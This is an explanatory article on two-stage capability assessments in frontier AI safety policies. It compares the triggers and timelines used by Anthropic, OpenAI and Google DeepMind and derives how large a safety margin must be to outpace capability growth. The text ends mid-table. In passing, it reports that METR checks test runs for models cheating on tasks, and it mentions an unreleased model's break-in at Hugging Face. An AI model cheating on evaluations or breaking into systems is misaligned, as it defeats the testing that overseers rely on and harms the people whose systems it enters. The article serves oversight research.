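# Capability growth between a warning sign and a confirmed assessment of an AI model

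## Two-stage capability assessment and the interval it creates

Two-stage capability assessment is a way to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. The developer first runs a quick, inexpensive test. If the result suggests that the model may be near a dangerous level, the developer carries out a slower, fuller assessment and uses the outcome to decide which protections the model needs. Several large AI companies include a version of this procedure in their frontier safety policies, which are public commitments to test their most advanced ("frontier") models for severe risks and to restrict or protect the models that pose them.

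METR, an AI safety non-profit, introduced the concept of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first one that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, and nine of them used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer sets in advance and at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

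### Why developers test twice

Establishing whether a model has crossed a threshold of this kind takes a good deal of work. Under version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic had to identify the most likely routes from the model to a catastrophe, design tests for the skills those routes require, and check that a poor score reflected the model's limits and not a fault in the test. The company also had to put effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. Because an attacker might steal the model or find a way around its refusals, testers had to work on versions without the usual safety training and consider what tools and extra training a realistic attacker could add. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar list of in-depth options, which includes attempts by human specialists to extract dangerous help, evaluations by outside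 organisations, and biology studies in a working laboratory.

No company can repeat a full assessment for every new version of a model, and new versions now come often. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. Automated tests can keep up with that pace. Experts periodically examine the models in more depth, partly to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

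The first test needs high recall (sensitivity), which means that it seldom misses a model that really is near the threshold. Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be justified. OpenAI wants both from its evaluations, but a test that takes few resources to run often gains recall by losing precision. In a two-stage design, false alarms are better than misses. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary full assessment, but after a miss the developer skips the second stage and continues work on the model as though it were safe until someone tests again.

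Two-stage assessment saves the most for companies whose models lag well behind the frontier, since they may not need a full assessment for a long time. METR's template policy for these companies, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations.

### From the last check to the safeguards

Six points in time matter in a two-stage assessment. The dates below are invented, for a model that is still in training.

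1. Last check (1 March). The developer finishes an assessment and finds the model well below the capability threshold.
2. Crossing of the trigger level (20 April). Training carries the model past the lower level at which the developer wants a warning. Nobody knows this yet.
3. Detection (1 May). The developer runs the cheap test and the score is above the trigger level. This is the trigger: the result or event in the first stage that starts a fuller assessment.
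4. Confirmatory assessment (4 to 29 May). In this slower second stage, testers work out whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. They examine a checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in its training, in this case the version of 1 May.
5. Decision (5 June). Executives or a committee read the findings and rule on whether the model needs stronger safeguards.
6. Safeguards in place (26 June). The developer finishes installing the protections that the decision calls for.

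The interval runs from the trigger until the developer has acted on the confirmed result. Here it lasts eight weeks. The model crossed the trigger level eleven days before a test revealed the crossing, so by 26 June it has had 67 days to grow beyond that level.

The safety margin, which some policies call a safety buffer, is the distance between the level that sets off the trigger and the capability threshold. The margin has to be larger than the model's capability gain over those 67 days for the safeguards to be in place before the dangerous ability emerges. In case the margin is too small, a developer can apply interim safeguards, which are protections used before it has confirmed the result or before the full required safeguards are ready.

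An interval of several weeks is realistic. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after preliminary tests of its Astra model, it could not rule out the most serious level of cyberattack ability. It confirmed 25 days later, in *Path to Astra*, that the model had reached that level.

During such a period, the developer may continue the model's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, or its post-training, the later training that includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Someone may also improve its scaffolding, the software around a model, such as tools, memory and loops that let it act as an agent. Better scaffolding allows the model to do more without retraining. A change of any of these kinds is a re-trigger if it starts a new assessment, whether an earlier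 one is still open or has closed. If no one examines the change, the developer may be left with a stale result, which is a confirmed result that no longer describes the model, scaffolding or use being decided on.

### Three designs

The most detailed public versions of the two stages come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's current rules are in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

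| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| First stage | Preliminary assessment | Scalable evaluations | Material capability change assessment |
| What starts the second stage | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Request from an internal advisory group that has seen the first results | First external release of a new frontier model, or a material gain in a later version |
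| Second stage | Comprehensive assessment | Deep dive | Critical capability assessment, with alert thresholds |
| Time allowed | "Ideally" about a month | None set | None set |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the group's advice | Internal governance bodies |

Anthropic decided whether a model needed a comprehensive assessment based on how far it had advanced since the last one. It measured this mainly by effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic defined a rise by a factor of K as an improvement on the relevant tasks equal to what K times the training computation would have given the earlier model. A new model trained with twice the computation, on algorithms twice as efficient, would thus have counted as roughly a fourfold rise. The company had no comparable scale for fine-tuning, better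 prompting and better scaffolding, so it required a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of such improvements had accumulated, whatever their effect. A model below both thresholds needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

This design had no fixed safety margin because it compared each model with an earlier one. A fourfold rise might leave one model far from a threshold and take another past it, depending on how close each had been at the previous assessment. Anthropic added in a footnote that if a model was found to be just barely below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold rise until stronger protections were ready. For the automation of AI research, the company also used a more direct marker, the ability to carry out a wide range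 of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic treated models without this ability as below the thresholds in that area, and would begin testing for the full threshold once a model had it.

OpenAI starts instead with the capability threshold. Each of its automated tests has an indicative threshold, a score the company chose beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI runs these tests on every model within the framework's scope before release and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from across the company. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has not crossed the capability threshold. It may ask for a deep dive if it wants more evidence, or it may find that the model has crossed and recommend safeguards at once. This last option skips the confirmatory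 assessment but risks imposing safeguards on a model that did not need them. A high score therefore does not automatically start a deep dive. The framework also does not specify a distance between an indicative threshold and the capability threshold, so a model that reaches the first may already have reached the second.

Google DeepMind decides at two points whether a model needs further assessment. Every new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release, but later versions first get a lighter check at the end of a round of post-training. The company uses measures such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks to decide whether to repeat the full assessment. The second decision comes during the full assessment and depends on alert thresholds, which Google sets "marginally earlier" than its capability thresholds, called critical capability levels. The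 framework does not specify how much earlier. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Of the three companies, only Google defines its warning level to allow for the possibility that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment.

Version 3.1 also added tracked capability levels, which are easy to confuse with alert thresholds because both lie below the critical levels. A note added in April 2026 to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents the new levels as a way to catch less extreme risks sooner. A reviewer at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that an alert threshold is an early sign that a model may be approaching a critical level,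 while a tracked level marks a capability that can cause significant but not severe harm. A tracked level is thus a capability threshold with its own assessment and protections.

The designs also differ in how they handle an inconclusive second stage, which may well occur close to a threshold. Anthropic's testers had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any relevant threshold, and if they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed one. Anthropic expected that there might be long periods when it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. OpenAI has no such default and relies on its advisory group's "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. A default like Anthropic's makes an inconclusive assessment less dangerous, but it can also lead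 to costly protections for a harmless model.

Only Anthropic gave a timeframe for the second stage, which was one month. The month began when the model became "notably more capable", not when testers noticed, so slow detection used up part of it. It covered the testing and the decision, but not the additional time needed to install stronger safeguards. Because the company wrote "ideally", it could miss this target without breaking the policy.

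Other companies have adopted the same outline with less detail. In the passages that METR reproduces, Microsoft describes a "deeper capability assessment" that rates a model's ability in a given area as low, medium, high or critical risk.

### Which designs are in force in December 2026

Google DeepMind's design is current. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, is the first version listed on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. The company was still using it in October, when its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed that model against both critical and tracked capability levels.

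Anthropic's two-stage procedure was still in effect, under version 2.2 of the company's policy, when METR compared the twelve policies in December 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the procedure with periodic risk reports, and it has said that it will seek outside review of them under certain conditions, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The old procedure is still the best one to reason with because it gave numbers for both the trigger and the length of the second stage.

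OpenAI's position is less settled. In May 2026 the company added a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and OpenAI (2026) stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". Then came the warning about Astra and, separately, a break-in by another unreleased OpenAI model at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the change more strongly, as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. The framework's emphasis on scalable evaluations, with deep dives to check them, is newer, dating from the April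 2025 revision.

Version 2 appears to remain in force, though OpenAI has promised a successor. OpenAI was still applying version 2 two weeks after the August announcement, when it declared Astra the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels. But OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level.

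### One checkpoint and a later decision

Testers need a fixed target, so they test one checkpoint with one set of tools and the elicitation methods they know at the time. The people who decide some weeks later have to judge whatever exists by then, which may be a model with more training, or the same model with better scaffolding and users who have learned to get more out of it. People can miss the difference when both have the same name. Google DeepMind treats checkpoints and versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, although it commits to further testing of new versions.

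The companies are aware of the gap. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Anthropic required its testers to forecast how much scores would rise before the next round of testing as a result of further training and elicitation. It also left some margin for modifications that a customer or thief might make to the model in the months after testing, but admitted that their effects are very hard to estimate. In the example above, the executives who meet on 5 June have a careful assessment of a version of the model that is five weeks old. To decide about the current version, they also need to know how much its capabilities have grown since 1 May, which the confirmatory assessment did not measure.

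## How capability rises while an assessment runs

In the example above, five weeks pass between the test of 1 May and the decision of 5 June. In that time, further pretraining, further post-training, better scaffolding, and more computation per use can each make the model more capable. Pretraining takes weeks or months and only the developer can continue it, whereas a customer can give a released model more computation within hours. Testers may also get better at elicitation, which raises scores even if the model has not changed.

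### Continued pretraining

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, and its abilities improve across most subjects at once. How much they improve depends mainly on the factor by which total training compute grows. A model gains roughly as much when its compute goes from 10 units to 20 as when it goes from 50 to 100. An assessment of fixed length therefore misses more growth early in a training run than late.

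In a 100-day training run at constant computing power, the compute used so far is proportional to the number of days elapsed. During an assessment that begins on day t and lasts d days, it therefore grows by a factor of (t + d)/t. For a 30-day assessment, that factor is 55/25, or 2.2, if testers begin on day 25, and 100/70, or 1.43, if they begin on day 70. If they begin on day 10, it is 4. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after the same fourfold rise in effective compute.

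The formula gives growth in compute, which can differ from growth in ability. A developer may add chips partway through the run. Many developers also save their best data for the end of a run and make smaller adjustments to the model then, so the last days can bring more improvement than their share of the compute suggests. If the assessment starts late, post-training may also begin before the testers finish.

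### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

Some post-training takes little enough compute to change a model within days. Davidson, Denain and colleagues found in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. On the computers in the example, 1% of the training run takes one day.

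Developers now use reinforcement learning on a larger scale. The model attempts many tasks, a program checks each result, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. Developers used this method heavily for the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight types of curve to four measures of AI capability. On three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the difference, because developers also began to use more computation on each answer within the same few months. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It is a set of programming tasks that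 allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of METR's new tests, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. A month of reinforcement learning will probably move a model further towards a cybersecurity threshold than towards a biological one, because a computer can check immediately whether a break-in has worked, while a laboratory experiment may take days.

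### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, provides a rare public comparison of two checkpoints under one name. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier checkpoint on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours by AISI's estimate. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It could not finish the other range, "Cooling Tower".

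AISI then received a newer checkpoint. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, which no model had managed before. AISI concluded that capability can jump noticeably without a new model release.

With only ten attempts, chance alone could produce a difference between three successes and six. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) provides broader evidence, combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. It places the version that Anthropic's partners received in April about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The early checkpoint scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of the trend. Subtracting gives a gap of about four months of ordinary progress between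 the two versions of Mythos Preview, though the intervals are so wide that the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The index covers only cybersecurity, and the gap is mostly in one skill, writing code that exploits a known weakness.

The difference between checkpoints may be smaller on a general index. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commentator dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data on Anthropic's models and guessed from matching dates that two unnamed entries were checkpoints of models Anthropic has also released. These entries differed from the released versions by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

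Developers' own reports seldom let readers compare a model's earlier checkpoints with its final one. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes tests throughout training and outside evaluators' access to an early snapshot, but reports results for the final checkpoint unless it notes otherwise. For its o1 model in 2024, OpenAI ran the tests for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions than the released one, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*.

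### Scaffolding, tools and more computation per task

A scaffold can give a model abilities it lacks by itself. It can store notes between steps, run the code the model writes and return any error messages, or have several copies of the model work on different parts of a problem. A programmer can write or improve a scaffold in hours or days, without access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

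Davidson and colleagues made the first broad attempt to compare such improvements with training. They defined an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which training compute would have to increase for a model without the enhancement to match the enhanced model's score. For example, GPT-3.5 inside an agent scaffold called LATS did better on a programming benchmark than GPT-4 with a simple prompt. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was more than 10. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5, and several had gains above 20.

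| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of pretraining) | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought: a prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS: an agent that explores and tests alternative actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
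| Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

These figures are rough estimates of past gains. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results from researchers who had reasons to choose benchmarks that made their methods look good. When extra training barely helps on a benchmark, the ratio becomes enormous, and one estimate in mathematics came to 1,200,000. The gains are also often narrow. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic and little else, whereas more pretraining helps with almost everything, so a gain of 5 on one test does not outweigh the 2.2-fold rise in the pretraining example. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that combining several enhancements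 would yield less than the product of their separate gains.

Newer evidence is less exact about how much scaffolding raises capability. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* relays AISI's finding, from two years of testing, that scaffolding remains a key factor in advancing frontier capabilities. AISI uses a simple scaffold when it compares models over time, and acknowledges that stronger scaffolds would draw more capability from them.

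More is known about adding computation when a model is used, which a tester or customer can do at once by paying for it. The model can then reason for longer, try more actions, or produce many answers for a program to pick the best from. In the 2023 survey, a small programming model that was allowed a million attempts per problem outperformed a model that was trained with about 100 times as much compute but limited to a thousand attempts.

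AISI measures this computation in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For its trend figures, it allows 2.5 million tokens per task. Of the six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt under that limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once the limit was removed. On the cyber ranges, AISI allows 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. A confirmatory assessment with a fixed token limit therefore measures what the model can do within that limit.

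These sources of growth also reinforce each other. Chain-of-thought prompting helps large models more than small ones, and AISI found that recent models benefit more from higher token limits than earlier models do. A scaffold that achieved little with the 1 May checkpoint may work well with the 5 June checkpoint.

### Elicitation and the lower bound

Better elicitation can raise a model's score without changing the model. If testers score 40% in the first week and 60% in the third, after they have found a better prompt and repaired a faulty tool, the model could already have scored 60% when the assessment began. The developer then learns that, when the warning sign appeared, the model was closer to the capability threshold than anyone thought. A pause in training would not have prevented the rise in score.

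It is hard to tell whether a higher score means that the first test was too weak or that the system has improved, because testers elicit ability partly through scaffolds and extra computation. One way to decide is to ask whether a capable attacker could have used the same method on the day of the warning sign. If so, the first test was too weak. If the method depends on a technique invented later, the system as a whole has improved.

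When METR assesses a new model, its staff first try it on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run the main set, with six attempts at each task, and look for cases in which the model cheated or ran out of tokens. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

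Developers differ in how hard they try to elicit dangerous capabilities from their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared their published methods. One developer allowed 12 attempts at each hacking challenge and took the most common of 32 answers to each multiple-choice question on biological risk, but often allowed only one attempt in its tests of self-improvement. Another tested a version without safety training but did not mention fine-tuning it for the dangerous subject it was tested on. The institute found no reported tests from some developers.

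OpenAI aims to approximate the capabilities an attacker could extract from a model. Its framework calls for testing with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. It also calls for fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. OpenAI still treats the result of any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It commits to accounting for this uncertainty, watching for new techniques, and reassessing its evaluations as needed.

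Davidson and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2023 and suggested a safety margin as a precaution. The size of that margin must be calculated separately, because the lower-bound argument shows only that a score just below the threshold is weak evidence of safety, however careful the test.

### Growth before and after release

Before release, the developer controls the pace of most of this growth. It can stop pretraining, postpone a round of reinforcement learning or withhold a new scaffold from its staff, and it can record which checkpoint existed on which day. It has less control over what its testers and engineers discover about a model they already have.

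After release, customers and outside programmers can also raise the model's capabilities by connecting it to new tools, writing scaffolds and spending more on each task. If the developer offers fine-tuning as a service or publishes the weights, they can train the model further too. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for GPT-4's training at around $50 million and found that fine-tuning sometimes cost less than 0.01% of pretraining. At that ratio, enhancing a model as expensive as GPT-4 would cost less than $5,000 in compute, which many organisations that could not have trained the model could afford.

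An outsider's improvement can be narrow and still affect whether a model crosses a threshold. The 2023 survey describes a system in which researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots. Given a one-line request, the system could look up a procedure, write the instructions for the equipment and synthesise several substances. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for such uses, limit how often a customer calls the model, or withdraw a feature, but it loses these options once it publishes the weights.

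### Whether growth is smooth or comes in jumps

Over several years, progress on benchmarks has looked fairly smooth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the most widely used measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. The paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period and about 131 days from 2023 on. The faster rate adds some 17% to the time horizon each month. For cybersecurity tasks, AISI's estimate of the doubling time at 80% success fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026.

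METR's time horizon trend holds up well to reanalysis, but the time horizons of individual models are much less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error, however, could more than double or halve an individual model's time horizon.

It is also unclear how far the trend applies to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, extrapolating the benchmarks gave time horizons 33 times as long as those observed inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The time horizon observed inside OpenAI also grew more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. AISI's cyber ranges have a similar weakness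 because they lack the active defenders that an attacker would often face.

A smooth trend across the industry does not guarantee smooth growth in one model during one assessment. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its time horizon was about 12 hours, up from about five. METR's faster growth rate implied about seven and a half. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her January forecasts for the year were already much too conservative. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result is consistent with either a large jump or no departure from the trend.

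Mythos Preview is the strongest recent candidate for a jump. Both it and GPT-5.5 scored well above AISI's cybersecurity trend, and in May 2026 AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Data from inside Anthropic has since favoured a faster trend. METR estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. A jump followed by faster growth remains possible, and dprkay found that this fits the data quite well.

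Some of the evidence for the doubled pace is not public. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of that material had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is right, an assessment that takes as long as before now misses about twice as much growth. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier. That part of the speed-up might not last. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable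 share of spending on compute.

Some jumps in measured ability come from the measurement scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. A model can thus go from handling three-minute tasks to handling 30-minute tasks with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold rises.

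In long tasks, a small improvement at each step can also greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as "The Last Ones" does, and the model has the same independent chance of success at each. With a 96% chance per step, it completes the whole attack 27% of the time, and with 98% it does so 52% of the time. This calculation is simplified, because a model can retry a failed step in a real attempt. Still, a model whose individual skills are improving slowly can quickly cross a capability threshold that refers to a complete attack.

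Growth of either kind becomes hard to see near the top of a test. The longest task in AISI's cybersecurity suite would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the long tasks every time. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Without such tasks for a given danger, a model can improve throughout the interval while its score stays at the maximum.

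## How much margin the trigger must leave

The safety margin a developer needs depends on how fast the model improves and how long the developer takes to notice, test, decide and act. Effective compute grows by multiplication, so the calculation is simplest on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is an equal step. A sixfold margin is 2.6 doublings.

### The condition

The safety margin must be at least the growth rate multiplied by the time the model has to grow, plus an allowance for measurement error. That time is the sum of the time between checks, the length of the confirmatory assessment, and the time it takes to decide and install safeguards. In symbols:

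M ≥ g × (c + a + s) + e

Here M is the margin in doublings, and g is the growth rate in doublings per month. In months, c is the time between checks, a is the time the assessment takes, and s is the time needed to decide and to install safeguards. The term e is the number of doublings by which testers may underestimate the model.

The formula has to include the whole time between checks because a model may cross the trigger level the day after a check. In the earlier example, the model crossed on 20 April and had 67 days to grow. If it had crossed on 2 March, the day after the developer's previous check, it would have had 116 days. The developer cannot know in advance when a model will cross, so it has to plan for the longer time.

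The same condition holds for growth measured in factors, except that factors are multiplied and doublings are added. If a model's capability grows threefold in the available time and testers may underestimate it by a factor of two, the margin must be at least sixfold.

A developer whose margin is too small can lower the trigger level, though this causes more false alarms. It can also check more often, test faster, have safeguards ready earlier or reduce capability growth. A complete pause sets g to zero while it lasts.

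### A worked example

A footnote in Anthropic's current policy gives two growth rates that suit a worked example. If training compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 9-fold. Anthropic would call the rate of progress doubled if two years of such growth happened in one year, making effective compute grow 81-fold. The company chose these numbers to illustrate what "double the rate" means, not to report measured growth.

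Suppose a developer checks a model every three months, takes one month to assess it, and needs two months to decide on and install safeguards. The model's capability can then grow for up to six months before the safeguards are ready. At 9-fold a year, it grows threefold in that time (the square root of 9), so a sixfold margin is enough and leaves a factor of two for measurement error. At 81-fold a year, it grows 9-fold, and with the same margin the model reaches the capability threshold after 4.9 months, about a month before the safeguards are ready.

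| Growth in effective compute per year | Growth in six months | How long a sixfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3-fold | 9.8 months |
| 35-fold | 5.9-fold | 6.0 months |
| 81-fold | 9-fold | 4.9 months |
| About 1,200-fold | 35-fold | 3.0 months |

The 35-fold rate is Anthropic's own rough estimate of average yearly progress between 2018 and 2024, quoted in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Responsible Scaling Policy). The company multiplied a 4.2-fold yearly rise in training compute by a 2.8-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency and an informally estimated 3-fold gain from post-training. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts almost exactly six months and leaves no room for measurement error. The bottom row of the table doubles the rate, and the whole margin could then be gone before the next quarterly check.

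Which row applies today is uncertain. Starting from 9-fold growth a year, the sixfold margin in the example becomes too small once progress is more than about 1.6 times as fast. METR's range for the recent speed-up at Anthropic is 1.3 to 3, so the margin may already be too small there. Progress at Google may have sped up less, since Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. The same margin could therefore be adequate at one company and too small at another.

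Under Version 3.4, Anthropic will also treat its models as having crossed the threshold for automated research if it observes or expects a doubled rate of progress and the automation of research is a plausible cause. One concern is that the other dangers on its list could then develop very quickly. If they did, g would rise for every danger at once, and a developer that had set its biology and cybersecurity triggers assuming slower progress would have to reset them all.

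### The sixfold buffers of 2023 and 2024

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. It planned to test after every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic expected that stopping exactly at a threshold would be difficult because developers train models in discrete sizes, testing in the middle of a run takes effort, and a serious test may require fine-tuning first. It made the buffer larger than the gap between tests so that training could continue during testing.

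In the worst case, a model just below the trigger level at one check would be at almost four times that level by the next. That would leave a factor of 1.5 from the sixfold buffer. Growth of 9-fold a year would use up this margin in a little over two months, and growth of 81-fold a year would use it up in about five weeks. The margin had to cover only the testing, because under this policy a positive result stopped training unless the stronger security measures were already in place. If a model still passed the real threshold during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to its weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

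The 2023 policy also addressed margins that were too wide. If a thorough analysis showed that a test had triggered more than sixfold too early, the company would write new tests before it resumed training. For more dangerous levels of capability, the company expected it might have to check after every twofold rise, or enlarge the buffer to allow for progress in post-training. Checking after every twofold rise would have left a factor of three for the assessment instead of 1.5.

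In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It roughly estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. It also promised to design warning tests so that it was confident a model would pass them before coming within a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical capability level.

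The warning could come as little as sixfold below the critical level, and the checks were also sixfold apart. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one check could therefore reach the critical level by the next, leaving no time to assess or protect it. Google DeepMind said that if a model set off the warning before the mitigations were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold or take other steps, such as more precise warning tests, but these responses help only if the warning comes in time.

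Both companies later dropped their numbers. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how much a model's scores would rise with further scaling and research. Anthropic still aimed to set a precise buffer, but considered the science of evaluations "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about its size.

The capability threshold is described in words, such as significant help for a novice with a biological weapon, so to set such a trigger, testers first have to translate it into a test score. They then have to work out what a model with one sixth of the effective compute of a model at the threshold would score on the same test, and put the trigger there. They can estimate this by plotting the scores of existing models against effective compute and extending the line. But if none of those models has reached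 the threshold, the upper end of the line is a forecast, and an error there moves the trigger by an unknown amount.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its fixed schedule with a plan to test its most powerful models "regularly". It said it might test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggested that its safety buffer was no longer adequate. Version 3.1 keeps this provision and also lets the company update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the model turns out to be far from the critical level. Testing more often reduces c in the formula and lowering the alert threshold increases M, so both can help keep the buffer adequate. Without a published number, however, outsiders cannot check whether the company has done enough.

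| Policy | When the developer checks | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|
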